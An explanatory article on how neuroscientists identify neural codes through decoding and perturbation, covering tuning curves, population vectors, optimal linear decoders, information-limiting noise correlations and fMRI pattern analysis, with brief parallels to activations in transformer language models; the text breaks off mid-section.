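# Finding neural codes by decoding and perturbation, in brains and in artificial networks

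## Population activity, decoders and interventions

A neural code is a regular correspondence between the activity of nerve cells and something else, such as the tilt of a line in front of an animal, the animal's position in a room, or the choice it is about to make. Neuroscientists look for these codes by decoding, which means recording activity and estimating from it what the animal saw or chose, and by perturbation, which means changing the activity and observing what happens to behaviour. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, including the ones behind AI language models, now use both methods. The two methods can give different results for the same activity, and scientists disagree about which result determines whether that activity is a code.

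### From spikes to vectors

Neurons signal to one another mostly with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike's shape hardly varies with what triggers it, so the information has to lie in the number and timing of spikes. The usual measure is the firing rate, which is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length. Finer timing may also matter, and researchers can capture more of it by using shorter windows and keeping the rate for each one.

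Show an animal a striped pattern at many tilts, average one neuron's firing rate over repeats of each tilt, and the plot of mean rate against tilt is that neuron's tuning curve. *Understanding multivariate brain activity*, a simulation study of noise in population codes, gives neurons of the visual cortex this curve:

$$g_k(s) = \alpha + \beta \exp\left(\gamma\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{90}(s-\varphi_k)\right)-1\right]\right)$$

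Here $s$ is the tilt of the stripes in degrees, $\varphi_k$ is the tilt at which neuron $k$ fires fastest (its preferred orientation), $\alpha$ is the baseline rate, $\beta$ is the range and $\gamma$ controls the width. With the study's values of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 19$ and $\gamma = 2$, the neuron fires 20 spikes per second at its preferred orientation, about 8 when the stripes are 30° away from it, and just over 1 when they are at right angles to it.

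The firing rate of one such neuron is an ambiguous measure of the tilt. If the neuron's preferred orientation is 90°, it fires 8 spikes per second at both 60° and 120°. A second neuron with a preferred orientation of 120° distinguishes these tilts, because it fires about 2 spikes per second at 60° and 20 at 120°. The pair of rates is (8, 2) for the first tilt and (8, 20) for the second. Neuroscientists therefore write activity as a vector, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_N)$, with one number per neuron. This vector is called the population response, and it is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. As the stripes turn through 180°, the average response travels along a closed loop in that space. Large populations also ease a trade-off that *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* describes. A neuron with a broad tuning curve responds to many stimuli but separates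 neighbouring ones badly, while a neuron with a narrow curve separates neighbouring stimuli well but responds to few.

All of these rates are averages. On a single trial, the spike count varies around its mean. The standard model of this variability is the Poisson process, in which the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean. In half a second, a neuron that averages 20 spikes per second produces about 10 ± 3 spikes, and one that averages 8 per second produces about 4 ± 2, so a count of six could easily come from either. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, found that variability also affects which stimuli a neuron encodes best. When variability is low, these are stimuli on the steep flank of the neuron's tuning curve, where a small change in stimulus causes a large change in rate. As variability increases, the best-encoded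 stimulus moves towards the peak.

Averaging over many neurons removes noise that is independent from cell to cell, but much of the noise is shared. In *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, recordings from a 10-by-10 grid of electrodes in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats showed that responses to the same image varied widely between repeats, and that activity at most recording sites rose or fell together. Shared variation with the stimulus held fixed is called noise correlation. How much it interferes with decoding depends on its direction in the population space. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* reports that even sharply tuned neurons varied from trial to trial when fish saw the same stimulus repeatedly, but that this variation lay largely at right angles to the directions that distinguished one stimulus from another. Such noise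 changes the population response a great deal but removes little information about the stimulus.

### Encoding models and decoders

An encoding model runs from the world to the neurons: it gives the probability of each population response for a given stimulus, $P(r \mid s)$. In *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, a theoretical study of neurons that fire according to an animal's location, $s$ is the animal's position and $r$ is a list of spike counts. The model treats the neurons' noise as independent, so the probability of the whole list is the product of the probabilities for the single neurons. (The cat recordings show how much of a simplification that can be.)

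A decoder runs the other way and estimates $s$ from $r$. One can build it by inverting an encoding model with Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(r)},$$

and taking, say, the most probable position. Or one can skip the encoding model and fit a rule directly. The simplest is a linear decoder, $\hat{s} = w \cdot r + b$, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. In both cases the researcher does the fitting, with the true stimuli at hand, and nothing in the procedure requires that any part of the animal's brain compute the same sum. What later stages of the brain do extract from a population response is its readout, and a decoder may or may not resemble it.

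With 500 neurons and 100 trials, a linear decoder has more adjustable weights than there are trials, so it can usually fit any set of labels, even ones from coin tosses. Researchers therefore fit the decoder on some of the trials (the training data) and score it only on the rest (the held-out data). Cross-validation repeats this with different trials held out each time. Researchers also commonly shuffle the training labels, refit the decoder, and confirm that held-out performance falls to chance.

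In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) used light to activate groups of 3 to 20 neurons in one visual area of the mouse brain. They then trained a decoder to identify the activated group from the recorded activity. Chance accuracy was 50%. On held-out trials, the decoder was right 88% of the time using all recorded neurons, including the stimulated ones. Accuracy fell to 73% without the stimulated neurons and to 65% without any neurons from the stimulated area. With shuffled labels, it was 48%. Activity in other areas therefore carried weak information about which group the experimenters had stimulated, though the data come from four sessions in two mice.

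Accuracy depends on the decoder as well as on the neurons. Mutual information is a measure that does not. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(s) = -\sum_i p(s_i)\log_2 p(s_i), \qquad I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s \mid r)$$

The mutual information $I(s;r)$ is how much knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, on average. Its unit is the bit when logarithms are to base 2. If stripes tilt left or right with equal probability, a response that always reveals the tilt carries 1 bit, an unrelated response carries 0 bits, and a response that indicates the correct tilt nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits.

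Estimating mutual information for hundreds of neurons requires the full probability distribution of their joint activity, which no experiment is long enough to sample well. Researchers can use decoders instead. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoder's performance on held-out data sets a lower bound on the information present. Better-than-chance decoding therefore shows that the activity carries some information. Failure is much weaker evidence that it carries none, because the decoder may be too simple. For example, a linear decoder can miss the relation entirely if a neuron fires strongly at both ends of a range and weakly in the middle. Mutual information also doesn't establish causation. It is symmetric between the two variables, and a population can carry plenty of information about a stimulus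 without contributing to anything the animal does.

### Ways of changing activity in a brain

To learn about causes, experimenters intervene. Their tools differ in how finely they can choose which neurons to affect, and when.

The oldest method of perturbation is the lesion, the destruction of a piece of tissue. A surgeon can choose the region but not the cell type, and the damage is permanent while the rest of the brain goes on changing. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, describes monkeys that lost part of the primary visual cortex and could no longer detect spots of light in the matching part of the visual field, but recovered within a month or two. Much of the recovery depended on the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Damage to the colliculus alone did not impair detection, but the monkeys stayed blind in any part of the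 visual field affected by both lesions. A test some weeks after a lesion therefore measures the loss and the compensation together. Researchers can test earlier by injecting a toxin that kills neurons at the injection site, then testing the animal the next day, before much recovery. Wurtz notes that monkeys given such an injection in a cortical motion area were worse at following a moving target with their eyes, but were back to normal about a week later.

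Researchers can temporarily silence a brain region with a drug, usually muscimol, which acts on the same receptors as the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, an injection of about two microlitres stopped all detectable spiking along the recording probe for sessions of 2.5 to 3.5 hours, and the tissue was normal again within about two days. The drug typically spreads less than 2 mm, so researchers have good control over where it acts. They have almost no control over timing, and cannot silence a region for only the half-second in which an animal makes a decision.

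In electrical microstimulation, by contrast, current from a fine electrode starts and stops within milliseconds, but it excites whatever lies near the tip, particularly nerve fibres, including those just passing through. Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018), in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, imaged the surface of the rat cortex during stimulation and found that even a single pulse evoked activity extending over a few millimetres.

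Optogenetics lets experimenters choose which type of cell to perturb. They insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into one genetically defined class of neurons, then use a laser to excite or silence that class. A popular way to silence a patch of cortex is to excite its inhibitory neurons. *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices in memory-guided sensorimotor decisions* reports that this stopped all spiking in the recorded excitatory-type neurons, even while the mouse watched a pattern at each neuron's preferred orientation.

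Optogenetic silencing spreads beyond the light beam. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that blue light fell to half its strength 135 micrometres to the side of the beam's centre. Yet the smallest patch they could silence was about a millimetre across, because neurons outside the light lost the input that normally keeps them active. When the light went off, activity rebounded above its normal level. Ordinary optogenetics also cannot readily target neurons by what they respond to. Cells tuned to vertical and to horizontal stripes may belong to the same genetic class and sit side by side, so one beam drives them together.

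Holographic optogenetics removes much of that restriction. A device shapes laser light into many small spots, each aimed at one light-sensitive neuron, so the experimenter can record which neurons respond to what and then activate a chosen set. Abdeladim and colleagues, for instance, picked ten neurons tuned to the same orientation and activated only those. Targeting is still imperfect. Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2026), in *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo*, note that a neuron may respond to light that lands 5 to 15 micrometres to the side of its cell body, or 20 to 50 above or below it. In their simulations, light aimed straight at the targets activated about four unintended neurons for every ten intended ones, and shifting the spots according to each neuron's measured sensitivity roughly halved that number. Laser power is another limit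 because it heats the tissue. *Three-dimensional multi-site random access photostimulation (3D-MAP)* gives this as a reason why the method can activate only relatively small groups of neurons at once.

### Units, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neural network consists of units, simple functions that loosely resemble neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum to produce one number. Units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights. The activation is the vector of values at a given layer for a given input. It corresponds to the population response in a brain, and a decoder of the form $\hat{s} = w \cdot r + b$ applies to it unchanged.

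Most language models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a running vector. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and thousands in larger models. Each layer takes the current vectors as input, computes an update, and adds it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

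In the update, attention first brings in information from the vectors at other positions, usually earlier ones, and then a block of ordinary units processes each position separately. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than replace it, so what an early layer adds can still be there many layers later unless another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

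An experimenter can read every activation in an artificial network, and the same input gives the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The variation that a decoder must handle therefore comes from differences between inputs, not from noise across repeats of one input. A researcher can also set a single activation, in one layer at one position, to any value and let the rest of the computation run from there, with a precision that no technique for brains comes close to.

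### What makes a pattern a code

A researcher must show more than that activity pattern $r$ varies with feature $s$ before calling $r$ the code for $s$. This requirement has become more pressing as recordings have grown larger. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by sixteen scientists and philosophers who disagree about what a representation is, points out that activity all over the brain, even in early sensory areas, correlates with an animal's movements, choices and engagement in its task. If correlation were enough, nearly all brain activity would count as representing nearly every feature.

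Researchers currently hold four views on when neural activity $r$ counts as a code for $s$. Some require only that a decoder can recover $s$ from $r$ in held-out data. Others reserve the word "code" for information that later stages of the same brain extract and use, and the framework of Pohl and colleagues includes such use among the marks of a representation. Under a stricter criterion, the experimenter must induce the pattern in the brain and obtain the behaviour that $s$ itself would have produced. A few, including the neuroscientist Romain Brette, hold that coding is the wrong description of what neurons do.

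## The view that a code is whatever a decoder can recover

The main argument for the most permissive of the four views, on which successful decoding is enough, concerns what the rest of the brain could possibly do. Suppose that a stimulus $s$ affects a later stage $z$ only through the population response $r$. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then says that

$$I(s;z) \le I(s;r)$$

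Processing can discard information about the stimulus but can't add any. If activity in the optic nerve were the same for red and green, no later area could tell the two colours apart, whatever its circuitry. The information in a population therefore limits what anything downstream can use, and a decoder estimates that limit from below. The theorem assumes that $r$ is the only route from the stimulus to later areas, but the monkeys that recovered vision through the midbrain show that the brain can have another.

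On this view, decoding is also a form of measurement. A decoder can establish that information is present before anyone knows what the brain does with it, just as a thermometer gives the temperature of a room whether or not anyone in it feels warm. Decoding has revealed differences that simpler summaries of activity missed. *Reading-out task variables as a low-dimensional reconstruction of neural spike trains* (Koren, Andrei and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from two visual areas in monkeys that were judging whether two successive images were identical or differed by a rotation of 3 to 10 degrees. The firing rate averaged over all neurons did not distinguish the two cases, but a weighted sum of the same spikes did. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) found only minor differences between cortical layers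 in the usual measures of how selective neurons are for orientation, but a decoder recovered orientation better from one middle layer than from the layers above or below it.

### The population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos and his group at Johns Hopkins University developed one of the best-known decoders, the population vector, in the 1980s. They trained monkeys to hold a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up, each 12.5 cm away in a different direction in three-dimensional space. They recorded 282 neurons in the arm area of the motor cortex, one at a time. For 224 of these, a cosine described the firing rate well:

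$$f_i(M) = b_i + k_i \cos\theta_i$$

Here $M$ is the direction of the movement, $\theta_i$ is the angle between $M$ and the neuron's preferred direction $C_i$, $b_i$ is an offset and $k_i$ is the depth of the tuning. Cosine tuning is broad. A movement 60° away from the preferred direction still produces half the maximum increase in rate, so no single neuron specifies the direction precisely.

To combine the neurons, the group gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length was the neuron's firing rate minus its offset, and the arrow pointed backwards if the rate was below the offset. The population vector is the sum of the arrows:

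$$P(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{224} \left(f_i(M) - b_i\right) C_i$$

Across the eight movements, it pointed on average 15.8° away from the true direction. In a second monkey, which supplied only 12 usable neurons, the error was 30.4°. Twelve neurons drawn at random from the first monkey gave a similar error (29.7°), so the increase was probably due to the smaller number of neurons rather than a difference between the animals.

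Since $\cos\theta_i = C_i \cdot M$, the sum equals $\left(\sum_i k_i C_i C_i^{T}\right) M$. If the preferred directions cover space evenly, the matrix in brackets is a number times the identity matrix, so $P$ must point along $M$. Cosine tuning and evenly spread preferences therefore guarantee the result, at least for average firing rates. The group had also used the same eight movements both to estimate the preferred directions and to test the vector. In a stricter preliminary follow-up with 88 neurons, the vector also predicted movements that began from new positions and went in new directions. *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets in Three-Dimensional Space* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) then extended the analysis to 475 directionally tuned neurons.

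The population vector also let researchers follow processes that have no outward sign. In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), a monkey had to move its arm in a direction 90° counterclockwise from that of a light. Before the arm moved, the vector turned gradually from the direction of the light to the direction of the movement, at an average of 732° per second, or about an eighth of a second for a quarter turn. In *Motor cortical activity during drawing movements*, monkeys traced spirals, and the vector reproduced the path of the hand throughout. In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002) computed a population vector from about 18 neurons while monkeys worked with a three-dimensional virtual display, and let the animals see the decoded movement as it happened. For prosthetic control, the information only has to be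 recoverable, whether or not the brain itself ever computes a population vector.

### The best linear decoder

The population vector weights each neuron without accounting for the noise it shares with other neurons. The Johns Hopkins group could not have measured that noise because they recorded the neurons separately. With simultaneous recordings, a decoder can account for shared noise and be more accurate.

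Suppose that stimuli A and B produce mean responses that differ by the vector $\Delta\mu$. Around either mean, the responses vary with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has each neuron's variance on its diagonal and the shared variation of each pair elsewhere. The output of a linear decoder with weights $w$ has means that differ by $w^{T}\Delta\mu$ and a variance of $w^{T}\Sigma w$, so the squared separation of the two stimuli, in units of the noise, is

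$$d'^2 = \frac{(w^{T}\Delta\mu)^2}{w^{T}\Sigma w}$$

To find the best weights, set the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero. This gives $(w^{T}\Delta\mu)\,\Sigma w = (w^{T}\Sigma w)\,\Delta\mu$. The bracketed terms are single numbers, and multiplying all the weights by a number doesn't change $d'$, so they can be dropped:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu, \qquad d'^2 = \Delta\mu^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

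If the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance for both stimuli, no decoder can be more accurate than this one. When A and B are equally likely, it is right 69% of the time at $d' = 1$ and 84% at $d' = 2$.

Two neurons are enough to show what the formula does. Give each a variance of 1 and the pair a noise correlation of 0.5, and vary how the two mean responses differ between the stimuli:

| Difference in means, Δμ | Best weights, w | d′² with correlation 0.5 | d′² with independent noise |
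|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1.33, −0.67) | 1.33 | 1 |

When both neurons respond more to stimulus A, shared noise makes the stimuli harder to tell apart. An upward fluctuation in both neurons looks like a response to stimulus A, and adding their responses together doesn't remove it. When the neurons prefer opposite stimuli, the decoder subtracts one response from the other and most of the shared noise cancels, so the correlation doubles $d'^2$.

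The second neuron responds identically to both stimuli, so it carries no signal. Yet in the bottom row of the table, its weight is half as large as the first neuron's, with the opposite sign, because it provides a sample of the noise that the decoder can subtract. A large weight therefore doesn't show that a neuron carries signal. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about brain imaging, where researchers had been mapping decoder weights and interpreting large values as the places where the brain represents the stimulus. They proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, $\Sigma w$ returns (1, 0), which correctly puts all of the signal in the first neuron.

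This complicates any biological interpretation of the weights. Koren and colleagues treat the weights of a linear classifier as if they were the strengths of synapses onto a single neuron that receives input from the whole population. They note that each weight is relative to the activity of all the other neurons. If an experimenter fails to record one neuron, the best weights on the others change even though nothing in the brain has changed. They also call the classifier's performance an upper bound on the information that can be extracted. This is compatible with the lower bound that decoding puts on mutual information, because the optimal linear decoder sets a maximum only for linear readouts of the recorded neurons, and nonlinear decoders and unrecorded neurons may offer more. In practice, researchers fit the decoder to a limited number of trials, so it usually falls somewhat short of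 the optimum.

### How shared noise limits large populations

Noise correlations between pairs of neurons are usually small, but their effect grows with the size of the population. Take $N$ neurons that respond identically to the two stimuli, with means that differ by 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair. The best decoder adds them up. The difference in the sum is $N$ and its variance is $N + N(N-1)\rho$, so

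$$d'^2 = \frac{N^2}{N + N(N-1)\rho} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Without correlation, this would grow in proportion to $N$. With it, $d'^2$ levels off at $1/\rho$, however many neurons the decoder has.

Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome used this kind of reasoning in 1994 to address a puzzle about motion perception. Earlier experiments had found single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that distinguished stimuli nearly as reliably as the whole animal did. A monkey that could average over thousands of such neurons should have done far better than any one of them. Recording from pairs of neurons in a motion area, they found an average noise correlation of about 0.12 and concluded that pooling more than about 100 neurons would help little. This is consistent with the formula, which at $\rho = 0.12$ has a limit of 8.3 and already reaches 7.8 with 100 neurons. The best possible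 $d'$ is then less than three times that of a single neuron.

The calculation assumes that all the neurons respond alike, which they don't. In a population with varied tuning, a decoder can subtract neurons from one another, as it does for the pair with opposite preferences, and escape most of the shared noise. Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues asked in 2014 which noise no decoder could escape. Their answer was noise that changes the population response in exactly the way that a change in the stimulus would. Split the covariance into a harmless part $\Sigma_0$ and a part that lies along the signal:

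$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \eta\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^{T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d'^2 = \frac{d_0^2}{1 + \eta\, d_0^2}, \qquad d_0^2 = \Delta\mu^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

As the population grows, $d_0^2$ can increase without limit, but $d'^2$ never exceeds $1/\eta$, as if the stimulus varied slightly from trial to trial. If noise shifts the entire population to the response it would normally give to a slightly more tilted line, no analysis of the population can reveal the error.

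Such information-limiting correlations are hard to find by measuring pairs of neurons. Suppose that each neuron's two mean responses differ by 0.2 standard deviations and that $d'^2$ can't exceed 20. The limiting noise then contributes only about 0.002 to the correlation between two neurons. Much larger correlations that may not harm the code at all will hide this contribution. The practical solution is to record very many neurons at once and see whether a decoder's accuracy levels off as more neurons are included.

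### Two measurements in the mouse

Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, built a microscope with 16 laser beams and recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each of five mice, mainly in the primary visual cortex. The mice watched moving stripes that tilted 30° to one side of vertical or the other. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's trials separately, which destroys shared noise but keeps each neuron's own responses, $d'^2$ rose in proportion to the number of neurons. In the real data it levelled off once there were more than about 1,000. The results fitted the curve that the theory predicts,

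$$d'^2(n) = \frac{I_0\, n}{1 + \varepsilon n}$$

where $I_0$ is the average contribution per neuron in the shuffled data and $\varepsilon$ averaged 0.0019. With that value, 1,000 neurons carry about two-thirds of the maximum information and 2,000 carry about four-fifths. The curve also explains why earlier recordings of fewer than 350 neurons had shown no levelling off.

As in the zebrafish recordings, most of the shared noise hardly affected decoding. In every mouse, the largest pattern of shared noise was about ten times as large as any other, but it lay nearly at right angles to the difference between the two stimuli. A much weaker pattern lay along the difference and imposed the limit on decoding. Rumyantsev and colleagues attribute this weaker pattern to noise from earlier stages, which passes through the same synapses as the signal and so comes to resemble it. Noise can also arise within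 the cortex. Huang, Pouget and Doiron (2022), in *Internally generated population activity in cortical networks hinders information transmission*, simulated networks of spiking neurons and found that activity generated by the network itself made the transmission of stimulus information worse.

Five other mice saw stripes tilted by only 6° to either side, and for these mice $d'$ levelled off at about 2.5. The researchers scaled this down to estimate that tilts of ±2.4° would give a $d'$ of about 1, which they took as the threshold of perception. They derived a threshold of ±2.3° from behavioural studies of mouse vision. They say the close agreement is probably a coincidence, but they conclude that noise in the visual cortex is an important limit on what a mouse can see.

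Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, reached the opposite conclusion. They recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice and trained linear decoders to judge whether stripes tilted more or less than 45°. To estimate the decoder accurately, they showed about 4,000 stimuli between 43° and 47°. The decoder was right 75% of the time when the stripes were 0.35° from the boundary, or 0.37° in higher visual areas. Mice in behavioural experiments need differences of 20° to 30°. The team concluded that the later stages that extract information from the visual cortex limit perception in mice, rather than noise in the visual cortex.

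The two neural thresholds use different criteria. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct, and 75% correct requires a $d'$ of about 1.35. At 75% correct, ±2.4° becomes about ±3.2°, so the two estimates differ by a factor of roughly nine. Marius Pachitariu, who co-wrote the higher-precision study, told his research campus, Janelia, that he suspected the contradiction arose because other groups recorded fewer neurons. He said that more neurons and more stimuli allow finer measurements. The stimuli also differed, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because Stringer and colleagues' thresholds less than doubled when they tried smaller, drifting or low-contrast stripes.

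More tellingly, the two studies differ in how much their decoders gained from taking correlations into account. In the experiments of Rumyantsev and colleagues, a decoder that ignored correlations did nearly as well as the best linear one, as expected if the noise that matters lies along the signal, where no choice of weights can remove it. In Stringer's recordings, a decoder that treated neurons as independent had a typical error of about 2.3°, and a linear decoder that allowed for correlations reduced it to about 1.0°. The noise that the second decoder subtracted was therefore not information-limiting. Either the stimuli and populations in the two studies produced different noise, or Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded too few trials to find the weights that would have cancelled it. They argue that they had enough trials, since their estimates had stabilised as they added more and a different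 method of fitting gave similar results.

They also reanalysed the public data from Stringer's team and reported that decoding levelled off there too. Stringer's team had seen no levelling off, but extrapolated to a threshold of about 0.1° for unlimited neurons and trials, which is still above zero, so the disagreement is mostly about where the limit lies. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) supports the existence of a limit. In recordings of hundreds of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, information about the direction of a moving stimulus grew more slowly than the number of neurons, and the team estimated that this information may saturate with far fewer neurons than the area contains.

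If a decoder separates 44.65° from 45.35° on held-out trials, the information was present in those neurons, whereas a plateau in precision may reflect the noise, the number of trials or the method of fitting. The high precision is hard to dispute for the stimuli that Stringer's team used. Its implications for perception are less clear, partly because the two teams compared their neurons with very different estimates of how well mice see. The ±2.3° comes mainly from tests of how fine a pattern a mouse can resolve, and the 20° to 30° comes from tasks in which mice had to report orientation. A mouse may do badly at a reporting task for reasons that have little to do with its eyesight.

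### Patterns in brain images

Most decoding in humans uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Each measurement covers a voxel, a block of tissue typically two or three millimetres across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Early fMRI studies mostly looked for regions that responded more to one kind of stimulus than to another, for example more to faces than to other objects.

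In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, cats and five kinds of man-made object, along with scrambled images, and recorded the pattern of responses across the voxels of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. They divided each person's data into two halves. They counted shoes as correctly identified if the pattern for shoes in one half correlated better with the pattern for shoes in the other half than with the pattern for bottles. This simple decoder, tested on held-out data, identified the categories well. It still worked when the researchers left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the category being identified, so information about faces, for example, was not confined to the regions that respond most to faces.

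This method can miss information carried by individual neurons within a voxel. If neurons that prefer vertical stripes and neurons that prefer horizontal ones are evenly mixed within each voxel, both orientations may produce the same total signal. A decoder will then fail even though the neurons distinguish the orientations perfectly. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, argue for combining recordings of neurons, which reveal how the timing and correlation of spikes affect information within a local network, with imaging, which shows how distant regions and the overall state of the brain influence that network.

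A decoder tests one distinction at a time, whereas representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, describes many together. The researcher presents a set of stimuli, measures how different the population responses are for every pair, and arranges the results in a table, which for 92 images covers 4,186 pairs. One common measure of difference is one minus the correlation between the two patterns. Another is $\Delta\mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which is the $d'^2$ of the best linear decoder for that pair. With the second measure, the table shows how well a linear decoder could separate each stimulus from every other.

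Because the table no longer refers to particular neurons or voxels, it can be used to compare different systems. No one can match a voxel in a person to a neuron in a monkey, or to a unit in an artificial network, but their tables have the same rows and columns and can be correlated directly. Kriegeskorte's team used 92 images to compare human fMRI with recordings of single neurons in monkeys and found similar tables in the two species, with a clear division between animate and inanimate objects. The table's limitation is that two systems can have identical tables even though their individual units respond to quite different things, because rotating all the population responses together changes the activity of each neuron but preserves every straight-line distance between the responses.

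### Dependence on the feature and on the decoder

A decoder can only be tested on features that the researcher thought to label. Georgopoulos's group labelled movements by direction and was able to decode direction. But neurons in the motor cortex also vary with the position of the hand, its speed and the force it exerts, and many of these change together in reaches from a fixed starting point. A decoder trained on such reaches may rely on any of them. Varying the starting point, as the group did, separates direction from final position, but not from every other property of the movement. Imaging has the same problem, since a decoder that tells shoes from bottles might be using the outline of the picture. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities, but only among the features they have listed, by training a decoder on one set of conditions and testing it on another in which those features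 no longer vary together.

The answer also depends on which decoders the researcher allows. In Stringer's recordings, changing the decoder more than halved the error for the same neurons. Allowing any decoder at all is a problem for the view. All the information the visual cortex has about whose face is being seen came through the eyes, so by the data-processing inequality the retinas must carry at least as much of it. A sufficiently powerful decoder, given enough data, could recover the person's identity from retinal activity. The view would then imply that the retina has a code for individual faces, and that what later areas do to the signal makes no difference to what it encodes.

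Some defenders could accept that conclusion, but the usual response is to allow only linear decoders, as researchers also do when they apply linear probes to artificial networks. Through extensive processing, the visual system turns light intensities into responses from which a weighted sum can recover an object's identity. A linear decoder can detect that change, which measuring mutual information wouldn't reveal. But the restriction needs a justification. Researchers commonly argue that a single neuron computes something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron one synapse away could recover whatever a linear decoder recovers. That argument already relies on a claim about how the brain extracts information from its own activity.

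## The view that a code is what the brain itself reads out

Many researchers count activity as a code for a stimulus only if later stages of the same brain use the information in it. Their main argument is that information can't affect what the animal does unless a later stage extracts it. Suppose that some neurons respond to a stimulus with a particular number of spikes and after a particular delay. A researcher who knows when the stimulus appeared can decode it from the delay. But a circuit deeper in the brain may receive no signal that marks the onset of the stimulus. That circuit can't use the delay, so only the number of spikes can influence the animal's choice. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) use cases like this to argue that most work on neural coding has studied the step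 from stimulus to activity and neglected the step from activity to choice.

### From decodable to represented

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Most of their counterexamples come from fMRI studies of the visual system, where researchers already know a good deal about what each area does.

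Motion is a counterexample, because ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy would pick the wrong area for the motion code. In an fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) and 65% accuracy from the middle temporal area (MT). Yet MT specialises in motion, and most of its neurons are selective for direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Later work traced the result to a bias in how V1 and its neighbours respond to different directions. MT lacks this bias.

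Linear decoders can recover line orientation from fMRI of V1, even though neurons with similar preferred orientations sit together in columns too fine for a typical voxel to resolve. The voxels may sample the columns unevenly, or the decoder may use a coarser bias related to position in the visual field, or it may pick up responses to the edges of the stimulus. If either of the last two explanations is right, the decoder does not use the columns.

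Failures to decode can mislead too. Single neurons in the front part of the monkey's face-processing system distinguish strongly between individual faces, but Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from fMRI of the same regions.

All of these cases compare blood oxygen with neurons, so they are weaker evidence against decoding from recorded spikes. But the general argument of Ritchie and colleagues doesn't depend on fMRI. Training adjusts a classifier to exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" for this reason. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates the problem with simulated data, in which features of decimal numbers were enough to decode a binary representation of the same numbers. Decoding worked because the two schemes map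 onto each other systematically, so its success did not reveal which scheme the simulated brain used.

### Whether a linear decoder can stand in for a neuron

Researchers who rely on decoding answer that a neuron could compute the same weighted sum as a linear decoder. Misaki and colleagues describe linearly decodable information as available to "a single unit receiving the pattern as input". If that is right, decoding shows that the information is already in a form the next stage can use.

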